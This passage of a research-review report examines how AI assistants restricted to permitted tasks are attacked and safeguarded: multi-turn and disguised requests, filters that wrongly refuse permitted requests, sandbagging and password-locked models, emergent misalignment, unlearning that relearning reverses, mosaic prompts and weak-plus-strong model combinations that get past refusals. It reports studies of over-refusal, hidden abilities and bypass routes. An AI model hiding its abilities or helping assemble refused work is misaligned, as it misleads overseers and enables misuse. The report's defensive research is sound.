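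The results were very different when an attacker persisted. Varshney and colleagues built an automated attacker that had up to five strategies for each rule and seven turns of conversation for each strategy. It got GPT-4o to break 25% of the rules at least once, and the small Qwen3-8B to break 84%. Conversation length was not the main cause. Five of the six models did about as well as in a single exchange, or better, when a few permitted questions led up to one plain prohibited question.

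The newest of these tests, *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), uses requests that involve several rules at once. For example, someone with diabetes asks which lunch to order. The assistant may describe the food but may not give personal medical advice, so it has to answer only part of the question. The researchers tested nine models on 900 such requests to 30 invented companies. Five of the models also received requests that each involved a single rule, and made errors on 2 to 4% of them. On the requests involving several rules, error rates ranged from 16% for GPT-5.5 to 49% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

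About 40% of the combined requests asked the model to answer a permitted part and leave out a restricted one, which is what a permitted-task list requires. GPT-5.5 got 13% of these wrong, Gemini 3.1 Pro 14% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 21%. All three models came out in the first half of 2026, and newer ones may do better. The testers picked requests likely to cause errors, so ordinary traffic would produce fewer. However, the grading program missed about 30% of the errors that people found.

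Such requests are common. Liu and colleagues had people label 1,000 exchanges with working chatbots. Nearly half involved more than one rule, and those went wrong about three times as often as the rest. The team also sent 30 combined requests to each of three American city chatbots, in Tampa, Denver and Seabrook, and judged 44 of the 90 replies wrong. A chatbot can therefore get excellent results when tested one rule at a time and still handle a large share of real questions badly.

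### Making the system stricter

Lei and colleagues tried two remedies that change only the prompt. One adds a reminder after the customer's message, telling the model to refer back to its system prompt before responding. The other tells the model to reduce the message to its simplest form and respond to that, which tends to expose a disguised request.

The reminder raised Llama-3.3 (70B)'s refusals of disguised requests from 4% to 85%, and the model still accepted 98% of permitted ones. But it made some other models refuse many permitted requests. Gemma-3 (27B)'s acceptance of these fell from 74% to 37%, and that of the inexpensive Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 97% to 57%. Either remedy raised GPT-5's refusals of disguised requests by about ten percentage points and lowered its acceptance of permitted ones by less than one. Results also varied by language. In Hindi, the reminder cut Mistral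 (24B)'s acceptance of permitted requests from 67% to 19%. A shop can't assume that wording that worked elsewhere will work with its own model and customers.

Filters also increase refusals of both prohibited and permitted requests. Choi and colleagues placed a small model in front of their assistants to screen each message. This raised the rate of correct refusals to about 97% for plain prohibited requests and 54 to 61% for disguised ones. But the assistants answered only 35 to 38% of permitted requests that looked like prohibited ones, down from 80% or more without the filter. Refusing some of these permitted requests to avoid giving a diagnosis makes a hospital's assistant more dangerous. In one, a user whose colleague had collapsed with chest pain asked for the number of the emergency cardiac unit and the right entrance for the ambulance.

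When off-list requests are rare, even an excellent filter can block many permitted ones. In its developers' own test, the best version of the Singapore filter caught 99% of off-topic messages, and 99% of the messages it blocked were off-topic. Half the test messages were off-topic, so these figures imply that the filter wrongly blocks about 1% of permitted messages. In the service with a million requests a day, it would block about 19,800 off-list requests and 9,800 permitted ones, so about a third of the blocked requests would be legitimate. Chua and colleagues also warn that real messages may differ from the invented ones they used, and that they worked mainly in English.

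Better training examples can reduce wrongful refusals with only a small loss of correct ones. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a model trained to refuse harmful requests within a topic while still answering harmless ones. Adding pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless, cut wrongful refusals near the boundary from 33% to 4%, while correct refusals fell only from 92% to 88%. Training on harmful political requests alone cut unsafe behaviour on broader tests from 26% to 0.1%, but raised wrongful refusals on a separate test from 2% to 74%.

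Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering to Say No*, found something similar with steering, which means adjusting a model's activations while it runs. They worked with older models that handle both images and text. In one test, a system prompt got these models to refuse at most 3% of off-list questions, while steering got them to refuse about 95%. But steering every request the same way also made a model refuse 97% of permitted questions. The team then added a component that leaves the activations alone when a question seems to be permitted, and wrongful refusals fell to 0.5% with no loss in correct ones.

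A model's ability to keep to a list may also carry over from one organisation to another. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on seven of their invented organisations and tested it on the eighth, a telecoms company. It refused about 60% of disguised requests, up from 0%, and still answered most permitted ones. If this holds more widely, model developers could do much of the training once, and a small shop would not need to pay for its own.

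### Is a harmless answer a safety failure?

OffTopicEval's plain off-list set consists of exam questions, so a bank's assistant would fail by telling a customer which planet is the largest. It seems odd to count this as a safety failure, since the answer harms nobody. Lei and colleagues argue that an assistant that answers a forbidden but harmless question "has fundamentally lost control", and they treat the failure as a sign that its other safeguards may fail too.

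That claim is too strong. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests whatever the system prompt says, and this training has little to do with company rules. When Varshney and colleagues left the company rules out of the prompt, the models often broke them, but a standard safety filter flagged at most 0.4% of the replies as unsafe. A model can therefore break a bank's rules and still refuse to help with a weapon. Lei and colleagues also cite the case in which Air Canada had to honour a refund that its chatbot had wrongly promised. But answering questions about refunds is well within an airline assistant's job, so limiting the chatbot to permitted tasks would not have prevented the error.

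Their argument is stronger where a list is meant to guard against unforeseen dangers, such as AutoRabit's advice on magic mushrooms, because developers can't train a model specifically to refuse requests they didn't foresee. The exam questions also cover medicine, law and virology, where a confident mistake from a bank's assistant could do serious damage.

There is also some evidence that one successful off-list request makes a model less likely to refuse the next, at least within the same conversation. Lei and colleagues took disguised requests that had already worked on an assistant for staff questions, then followed each with another off-list request. Llama-3.3 (70B)'s refusal rate for plain off-list requests fell from 99.6% to 53%. Two of the other four models still refused nearly all plain requests, but all five became much worse at refusing disguised ones.

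Missed off-list requests matter most when the assistant can take actions or when the model has a dangerous ability that its developer could have removed. In the service with a million requests a day, more than 1,400 of the 1,550 off-list requests that get through are disguised. Some of the users who disguise their requests probably only want free help with homework, but the operator can't tell which ones without reading the conversations.

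## How ability spreads from permitted tasks to others

The harm an off-list answer can do depends on the model's abilities, and a list of permitted tasks doesn't show what those are. This is partly because training on one kind of task often makes a model better at others, an effect researchers call transfer.

### Why training for one task improves others

A language model uses largely the same parameters for every task, so training it on one task can change how it does the others. This matters most when two tasks require the same skill. To repair a program, a model has to find where the code does something its author didn't intend, and someone trying to break into the program looks for the same thing. Training a model to repair programs will therefore probably also make it better at attacking them.

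Anthropic described a case of this in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) that the company "did not explicitly train" the model to hack. They attribute its hacking skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also made it better at fixing flaws.

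In one test, Mythos Preview tried to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to take control. It succeeded 181 times. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. The test left out the browser's sandbox, a layer that contains such attacks, so these exploits alone would not have taken over an ordinary user's computer.

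Another test covered about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash a model could cause in each on a five-point scale. Opus 4.6 reached at most level three, and only once, while Mythos Preview reached level five, full control of the program, on ten targets. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a program and had a working exploit the next morning.

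The explanation for the jump is the developer's own judgement about how it trained the model. It is also weaker than it may sound, because a model can learn about attacks without explicit training in them. In a few tests, Mythos Preview referred to previously published exploit walkthroughs.

Such a rapid change is a problem for anyone who writes permitted-task lists. Only a month earlier, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. A company could reasonably have listed "help with code" as a low-stakes task on that basis. If it then upgraded to a model like Mythos Preview, the same unedited list would cover a much more dangerous system.

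Some tasks on the list are dual-use, meaning they serve both harmless and harmful ends. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that an earlier search with Opus 4.6 had confirmed only 22 security flaws. Mozilla makes Firefox, so its security team should look for flaws in it. An attacker would want the same search, and the model would receive the same code.

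### Finding abilities that a model doesn't show

Ability spreads in ways that developers don't plan, so they have to test for it, and an ordinary test can miss a lot. Elicitation means bringing out abilities that a model has but does not show in ordinary use, for example through better instructions, more computation, extra tools or a little further training.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) define a model as exhibiting an ability if it gives good answers to a representative set of questions, and as possessing the ability if some reasonable prompt would get it to give those answers. A prompt that tells the model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but one that contains a French dictionary is not, because it supplies the ability. On this definition, it is hard to show that a model lacks an ability, because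 a prompt that nobody has tried might draw it out.

Greenblatt and colleagues hid abilities in a model so they would know what elicitation methods should recover. They trained the model to answer at full strength when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. For tasks with long answers, such as writing programs, further training on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability without the password. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one hidden skill could also recover others, even skills behind a different password.

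One example is far too little to teach a model to program, so the training must have brought out an ability the model already had. Poor performance in ordinary use is therefore weak evidence that a model is harmless.

A larger exercise led by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar result with a 70-billion-parameter model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team hid abilities and another tried to find them. Prompting did not reliably reveal the hidden abilities. Training on one correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every locked model, but demonstrations from tasks that the models already did normally had no such effect. This seems to conflict with the 2024 finding that unlocking one skill unlocks others. The results probably differ because Greenblatt and colleagues took their examples from skills that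 were themselves locked.

An evaluator therefore needs at least one good example of the ability. Evaluators can write examples for known dangers, but a permitted-task list is supposed to protect against dangers that nobody foresaw, for which nobody has written an example. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hide an ability for other reasons.

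Intervening on a locked model's internal activity can also recover its hidden abilities, without retraining. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) did this in models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Anyone who can download an open-weight model can try it.

Tests can also miss an ability by ending too early. AISI has a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model it tested finished the attack until it was allowed at least 30 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A tester who stopped at one million would have concluded that the models couldn't do it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about ability is only a claim about a test set-up if it leaves out the method used to draw out that ability.

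### Learning a hazardous skill from harmless answers

Ability can also pass from one company's model to another's. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) asked a protected model harmless questions in subjects close to a hazardous area of chemistry. They trained an open-weight model on the answers, then tested it on tasks from that hazardous area.

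They measured how far the training closed the gap between the open-weight model and an unrestricted version of a stronger closed one:

Share of gap recovered = (trained score − original score) / (stronger model's score − original score)

A result of 0 means the training closed none of the gap, and 1 means the open-weight model caught up completely. On the main measure, the best of four open-weight models recovered 38.8% of the gap and the smallest recovered 24.7%.

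The effect grew with the ability of the model that supplied the answers. With a newer source model, the same open-weight model recovered 71.1% of the original gap. More training answers also helped, although progress on some tasks levelled off early. Answers from a more distant branch of chemistry recovered less than 12% of the gap, even though their style and length were much the same. The gains therefore probably came from learning about the subject rather than from copying a more polished way of writing.

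These scores compare written instructions and don't show that anyone could carry the instructions out. Another AI model did the grading, and it agreed with human experts about which of two answers was better in 88% of comparisons.

The protected model's refusals still cut the gain by about a third. Training on answers to harmful questions recovered 50.9% of the gap, while training on answers to a comparable set of harmless questions recovered 33.7%. A stronger source model can more than make up for this difference.

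A list as narrow as the shop's would block this route because it excludes every chemistry question, but a chemistry tutor's list would allow the questions because a student might ask them. Inspecting each answer for danger would not help either, since the answers are harmless and the danger arises only when someone trains another model on them. This route differs from splitting a harmful project into harmless parts, where a person combines the answers directly.

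### Narrow training that changes unrelated behaviour

Behaviour can spread in the same way as ability. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. When they asked it about unrelated subjects, the model sometimes gave malicious answers, such as recommending violence to make money quickly. They called this emergent misalignment.

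The model misbehaved in about 20% of its answers to eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards because the results were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better estimate of how the model behaved in general.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reproduced the effect and extended it to bad advice on health, law, personal finance and other subjects. A model trained on incorrect advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct advice about the same subjects had no such effect. The researchers also found a pattern in GPT-4o's internal activity that they associated with a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made the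 original model misbehave, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. On this account, bad examples bring out a general character the model had already learned from its training text.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that fine-tuning switches a model wholesale to an evil character. They compared the original model's internal representation of each test question with its representation of the training data. The further apart the two were, the less malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The correlation averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking. This average somewhat overstates how well the method predicts malicious answers, because it uses whichever layer of each model gave the best result. The format of the training data mattered as well as its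 subject. Examples written as code produced, on average, about half as much misalignment as the same content written as advice or conversation.

Replications differ on how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but among 12 open-weight models, they found it in both training runs for only two and in one run for three others. The two that showed it in both runs each have more than 200 billion parameters, and the researchers concluded that larger models are more susceptible.

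Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear link to size. They trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and tracked eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. Their score is the rise in bad behaviour as a share of the room left for it to rise:

Shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

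For example, if a model deceives people in 20% of answers before training and 60% afterwards, the shift is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. The average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, a fairly small model.

Both ends of that range may be misleading. Ministral also lost general ability, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the training may have left much of it unchanged. Differences in training data probably explain part of the disagreement about size. Schreiber and Goldstein mainly used insecure code, which produced a rate of zero on Betley's eight original questions in the newer study.

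### When the side effects don't appear

Developers who fine-tune a model to keep it on task can help prevent emergent misalignment, first of all by using correct training data. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI saw the effect when they trained models on wrong advice but not when they used correct advice. The apparent purpose of the examples also matters. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), most of the original effect disappeared when the insecure code came with an educational explanation, although a later study of open-weight models still found some misalignment.

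Stopping training early often avoids misalignment while keeping most of the skill. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and found that the models usually learned the task before their other behaviour got worse. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, an earlier copy had at least 90% of the skill and no measurable misalignment. In the other two, the last copies before misalignment appeared had 75% and 87% of the skill.

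Mixing ordinary conversation into the training data may also help. *Activation Oracles* (2025) did this when training six models on bad advice. Five showed a negligible effect, while the sixth misbehaved in 18% of cases. A little more training can also reverse misalignment that has already appeared. The OpenAI team suppressed it completely with 200 harmless examples. However, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that one apparently rapid recovery depended largely on the length of the training answers, so a developer shouldn't assume that a repair will hold.

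Suppose the shop fine-tunes its assistant on old conversations between customers and staff. If the staff answered honestly, the shop has little reason to expect trouble, but if they routinely misled customers about refunds, it would be training the assistant on a narrow kind of bad advice. Asking the finished assistant about politics or money would be a sensible check but not a sufficient one, because the assistant could also deceive customers about refunds while doing a permitted task. In the tests by Domingues and colleagues, deception rose in every model and was the largest shift for nine of the 13 datasets.

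### What a deployment exposes

One defence of permitted-task lists is that transfer is uneven and most narrow uses never expose the extra ability. Much of this evidence also supports that defence. Harmless chemistry answers helped much less when they came from a distant branch of the subject. Opus 4.6 was good at finding flaws in software but almost never managed to exploit them. A shop's AI assistant that can discuss only orders gives users little chance to benefit from the underlying model's hacking ability, if it has any.

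The model's set-up matters as much as the list of permitted tasks. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a program's source code, an isolated computer to run it on, and tools for experimenting. In independent tests, AISI explicitly told the model to attack and gave it network access, and found that it could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks. The shop's assistant would have none of this. It might have a function for looking up orders and a limit of a few thousand tokens per conversation, whereas AISI's long attack used tens of millions.

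*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) makes the related point that published scores mix what a model can do with what the surrounding software lets it do. For a shop, this combined performance is what matters, because its customers can reach only the whole system. The shop can measure it by testing the assistant exactly as customers will use it. The model's developer can't know what every customer will build, so it needs to test the model with the best elicitation it can manage.

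However, limiting an AI's tools does little to stop it from writing harmful text. A user who gets past the shop's restrictions can still paste in code and ask what is wrong with it.

Sceptics also doubt that greater ability leads quickly to greater harm. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that some of them point to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and launched without causing a catastrophe. This is fair evidence that a dangerous ability doesn't cause disaster as soon as it is released. But it doesn't show whether safeguards, better defences or a shortage of capable attackers prevented one, and each of those could change.

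Anthropic (2026) limited access to Mythos Preview to selected partners, including Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could fix important software first. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), the model's skill at writing exploits was one of the main reasons for the limited release. The partners needed that skill for defensive work, so a list of permitted tasks that excluded it would have defeated the purpose of giving them access.

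The gap between two related abilities can also close before anyone updates the list. The gap between finding and exploiting software flaws narrowed sharply in a single release, and Anthropic's models have improved since. Epoch AI describes Claude Mythos 5 as a modest advance on Mythos Preview in hacking tests, and Anthropic reports that its later Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 match or exceed Mythos 5. A shop that rents its model should repeat its tests after every upgrade, even if its list and instructions stay the same.

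A deployment's limits don't constrain someone who downloads an open-weight model and supplies the tools, the 30 million tokens and a few good training examples. To deny that person a dangerous ability, the developer has to keep the model from learning it, for instance by filtering the training data, or remove it before release.

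## Training models without the off-list abilities

Developers have three main ways to produce a model that lacks an ability. They can leave the relevant material out of its training data, train a finished model to lose the ability (unlearning), or build a small model for a single job.

A successful method makes the model bad at the unwanted subject while leaving it good at everything else. For an open-weight model, the effect also has to last when someone tries to train the subject back in, a property researchers call tamper resistance.

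### Filtering documents

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. Some were trained on all the text, and others on the text without material related to biological weapons. To find that material, the team had a language model extract key terms from about 24,000 documents on hazardous biology, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. The strictest filter discarded all the flagged documents, about 8% of the main training set. A milder version used a small classifier late in training to keep flagged documents that looked harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

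O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The standard test was easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scored 46%. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version that never showed the choices side by side. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

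The team then tried to train the knowledge back in, using the same 24,000 documents. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens, over ten times as much as models whose safeguards were added after training. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly weakened one such safeguard, circuit breakers, but did not restore the filtered models' missing biology knowledge.

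*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a 10,000-step run costs about $50 if the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues accept that computation is a weak barrier and expect the text to be harder to obtain. The documents and test questions they used had cost over $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. Filtering therefore protects best where expert text is scarce. It would do little to stop a determined person from restoring a model's knowledge of ordinary medicine, because research papers are easy to download.

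An attacker may not need to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models then answered well, much like the unfiltered one. A filtered model with web search could therefore help with a subject left out of its training, although its user could have run the same search. Adding circuit breakers stopped the models from using the supplied facts, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the facts.

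### Filtering individual tokens

Document filters are crude because they have to keep or discard a whole article about indoor farming that may contain one sentence on disease. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They tested the method on medicine because their models, with at most 1.8 billion parameters, were too weak to show dangerous abilities. A classifier marked the medical tokens, and the training process ignored them when adjusting the model. In one version, it also replaced them with a blank.

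The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Rathi and Radford estimate that an unfiltered model needs less than 1/7,000 of the training computation to predict medical text as well as a token-filtered model, and about 1/30 to match a document-filtered one.

Restoring a filtered model's medical knowledge took 13 times as many tokens as reversing a leading unlearning method, but it takes far less training than that ratio suggests. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) gives the absolute number of tokens of medical papers that models of about one billion parameters each needed before they could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The paper also tests active suppression, in which every 50 ordinary training steps are followed by one that makes the model worse at predicting medical documents.

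| Method | Medical tokens needed to catch up | Added loss on biology questions |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 100,000 | 0.44 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 150,000 | 1.13 |
| Token filtering | 230,000 | 1.01 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2,090,000 | 0.59 |

Loss measures how poorly a model predicts the right answer, so the last column shows the damage to the model's knowledge of a neighbouring subject, which the researchers wanted to keep. Suppression gave by far the most protection, with moderate damage. Even so, two million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's original training text.

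However, models catch up on medical prose more easily than they regain medical knowledge. Well after the suppressed model had caught up on prose, it still did worse on medical questions than the merely filtered model. That may partly explain why the models in *Deep Ignorance*, which were tested on questions, resisted retraining for so much longer.

### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning starts with a trained model, a set of texts to forget and a set to keep. One common method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), trains the model so that unwanted text produces activations close to a random pattern, while activations for other text stay about the same. The developer then checks that test scores have fallen on the unwanted subject but not on others. Unlearning costs far less than training a new model, but it often appears to work only until someone trains the model further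 and the unwanted ability returns.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) tested several common methods on knowledge from a model's original training. Its attack recovered at least 88% of the accuracy the model had before unlearning in every case where unlearning had left it otherwise usable. Newer methods have mostly done no better. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), 200 training steps restored nearly all of the hazardous-biology score, whichever of three methods had lowered it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that answers can also return after training on harmless examples that share only the format of the forgotten ones, so an attacker may not need texts on the forgotten subject, and a company could undo the unlearning by accident.

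*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), however, provides some evidence that forgetting can survive retraining. It describes a model that was trained to forget facts on five topics and then retrained on two of them. After 1,000 steps of retraining, the model could answer only 9 of 60 questions on the other three. But forgetting a small set of facts is easier than forgetting virology, where thousands of facts support one another.

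Unlearned models can also appear to resist regaining an ability because they are damaged. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that some models regained little because their general abilities had collapsed, whereas one unlearned with RMU kept those abilities and regained 27 percentage points of accuracy. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) reports that when models write out their reasoning, RMU can remove the final answer while the written reasoning still points to it.

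Unlearning is more useful for a model that a company keeps on its own computers than for an open-weight model. If a customer's fine-tuning brings the knowledge back, the company can repeat the unlearning with little compute before anyone uses the model. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model has no reason to repeat the unlearning.

A compromise is to plan for removal during the original training. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved some of a small model's parameters for biology, directed what the model learned from biology articles into those parameters, and deleted them after training. Regaining the biology took 92 million tokens, about the same as with document filtering, but only 13 million after RMU. The method needed about 6% more computation to reach the same general ability, but it was less affected by articles that the classifier had missed.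 A developer can also make two versions from one training run and give the version with the ability only to trusted users.

### Why a filter is not a permitted-task list

Like a prohibited-use list, a training-data filter covers only the topics that somebody thought to name. In tests on protein models, Maiwald and colleagues found that removing some virus families from the training data had little effect on how well a model handled the families left in.

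Filtering also works better for removing knowledge than for preventing behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate than models that had seen it. They suspect that precise facts come from a small share of documents, while a tendency to be rude or go along with harmful requests doesn't depend on any particular fact. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds filtering more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

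A model may also infer what the filter removed from what remains. For example, if the name of Anna's mother is removed but the names of Anna's sister and the sister's mother remain, the model can probably guess the missing name. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) tested four unlearning methods on such family facts. None could reliably remove both a fact and the other facts that imply it while keeping 80% accuracy on the rest.

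Training on permitted data can also restore part of an ability that filtering left out. Maiwald and colleagues took a protein model trained without viral proteins and trained it further on laboratory results for non-viral ones. This closed 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model in predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins on one set of tests, and 33% on another. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed ahead.

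It is unclear how far general reasoning can make up for filtered-out training data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats it as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from filtered data. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, but those models were tiny by current standards. Rathi and Radford warn that a much larger model might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses.

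Filtering can also make a model worse at permitted tasks. Rathi and Radford's token filter slightly reduced performance in biology, though not in other sciences or the humanities. That loss may be acceptable in a chatbot that handles parcels but not in one that tutors biology students. The problem is worse where the wanted and unwanted abilities are nearly the same, as with defending software and attacking it. Filters also make mistakes. Shilov and colleagues note that when the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* was set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, more than half of the documents it flagged were not hazardous.

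Outsiders can rarely tell how much of a commercial model's training data was filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering, but none explained precisely what they had removed or how well it had worked. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), one of the more recent accounts, describes filters for personal data and sexual content and leaves filters for individual harms to future work.

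### Small specialised models

To train a model only for a list of permitted tasks, a developer would have to limit the training data to material for those tasks. The model can then fail to learn a permitted task, because some narrow skills depend on broader ones. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained small networks to tell whether the number of ones in 16 positions was odd or even. None of 40 networks learned this when trained only on the full task, even after two billion examples. When the training also included four easier tasks, each covering four of the positions, 27 of 40 succeeded. The researchers call the task contrived and point out that narrow training works well in many fields.

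Another approach is to remove parts of a general model. Michaud and colleagues did this with a one-billion-parameter language model, then retrained what was left on Python code. For a given size and amount of data, this worked better than training a small model from scratch. But removing parts at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed least relevant to Python, so the skill doesn't appear to sit in one part of the model that a developer can keep while discarding the rest. The team did not test which other abilities survived, which matters more for safety than how well the model writes Python.

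General models still tend to do better on tasks that need reasoning. *Specialized Decision Models vs. General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) compared Jev, a model built to choose from a fixed set of answers, with 19 language models. Jev was competitive on some tasks but came last on a set of mathematics questions, 17.7 percentage points below the median leading model.

Specialised models perform much better when the task is narrow and the output has a fixed form. Rathi and Radford trained a pair of small models, with 122 million parameters in total, to mark medical words for their filter. The pair scored 0.88 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed words and false alarms, while a general-purpose model three times the size scored 0.81. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026), small models trained to extract relationships from text, such as who works for whom, rivalled leading models that had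 received no examples. Specialising can also help with open-ended work. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026), Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues gave a seven-billion-parameter model extra training on German medical text. It then won about 3.5 times as many comparisons as before against a model more than three times its size, though it became wordier and sometimes mixed languages.

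The German model is unusually good at medicine, but it began as a general model and its extra training was not meant to remove any abilities. Even a model that is narrow from the start may not be low-stakes. Protein models could help someone design a more harmful virus, so developers have tried leaving viral proteins out of the training data. Maiwald and colleagues did the same with models of up to three billion parameters, then restored the lost performance for less than $80 using public data.

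The clothing shop has a safer option because its task is narrow and harmless. It could train a small classifier to sort each message into one of 20 categories, such as a late parcel or a missing refund, and have ordinary software look up the order and fill in the matching reply. Like older shop chatbots, this system could send only replies that staff had written. It would handle common questions well, but a customer with an unusual problem would have to wait for staff.

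## Harmful projects made up of permitted tasks

An assistant can do only the tasks on its list and still contribute to serious harm if someone combines its answers, as the parcel thief does with a thousand delivery times. A filter that checks one request at a time can't prevent this without also refusing honest users. Suppose a harmful project has five parts, and honest users also ask for each of them. If the filter allows these requests, the person behind the project can collect the five answers and combine them outside the filter's reach. A more accurate filter wouldn't help, because this one already classifies every request correctly.

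### What the theory proves

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, call such a series of requests a mosaic prompt. They describe a forbidden text as a set of permitted pieces plus a structure for fitting them together. Someone who knows the structure needs only the pieces from the model. One of their examples is a malicious program whose functions are all common in ordinary software.

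Splitting a harmful project into permitted tasks helps someone only if the pieces contain something they lack and they know what to ask for. For example, a model that will supply any letter of the alphabet can supply every piece of any dangerous document, but the letters are useless to someone who doesn't know what order to put them in.

The paper also contains an impossibility proof, which is about disguised answers rather than combined ones. It concerns a filter that reads a model's outputs and judges them by their meaning, and it rests on three assumptions:

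1. The model can apply any reversible rewriting that a user describes, such as a cipher, to its own answer.
2. A forbidden answer stays forbidden after rewriting if the user can reverse the rewriting.
3. The filter doesn't know which rewritings the user can reverse.

For any answer that the filter allows, such as a soup recipe, some reversible rewriting turns a forbidden text into that answer. The user might know how to reverse the rewriting, so the filter has to block the answer. Because this applies to every answer, the filter must either block everything or allow everything.

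The proof is valid, but it doesn't show much about how well a filter will work in practice. It treats an answer as unacceptable if it could possibly hide something, whereas real filters work with probabilities. The user also has to tell the model which rewriting to use, and a filter that checks requests as well as answers may detect that instruction. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their proof doesn't cover such filters, and they don't consider methods that read a model's internal state. Mosaic prompts are a bigger problem in practice, because they can get past a filter that checks both requests and answers if it judges each exchange separately.

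### Combining two models

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested attacks that combine two models. The strong model refuses harmful requests, and the weak one accepts them but often carries them out badly. The attacker gives the hard, harmless part of a job to the strong model and the easy, harmful part to the weak one.

The table shows how often this worked for some of the pairs tested. If a model on its own was tested both by asking it outright and by splitting the job, the table gives the higher success rate.

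| Task | Weak and strong model | Weak model alone | Strong model alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a planted security flaw | Llama 2 70B, Claude 3 Opus | 3.3% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Scripts for hacking | Mixtral 8x7B, Claude 3 Opus | 10.8% | 1.5% | 21.5% |
| Nude images, everyday activities | Stable Diffusion v1.5, DALL-E 3 | 4% | 0% | 14% |
| Nude images, unrealistic settings | Stable Diffusion v1.5, DALL-E 3 | 2% | 0% | 30% |
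| Nude images, yoga on a beach | Stable Diffusion v1.5, DALL-E 3 | 12% | 1% | 54% |

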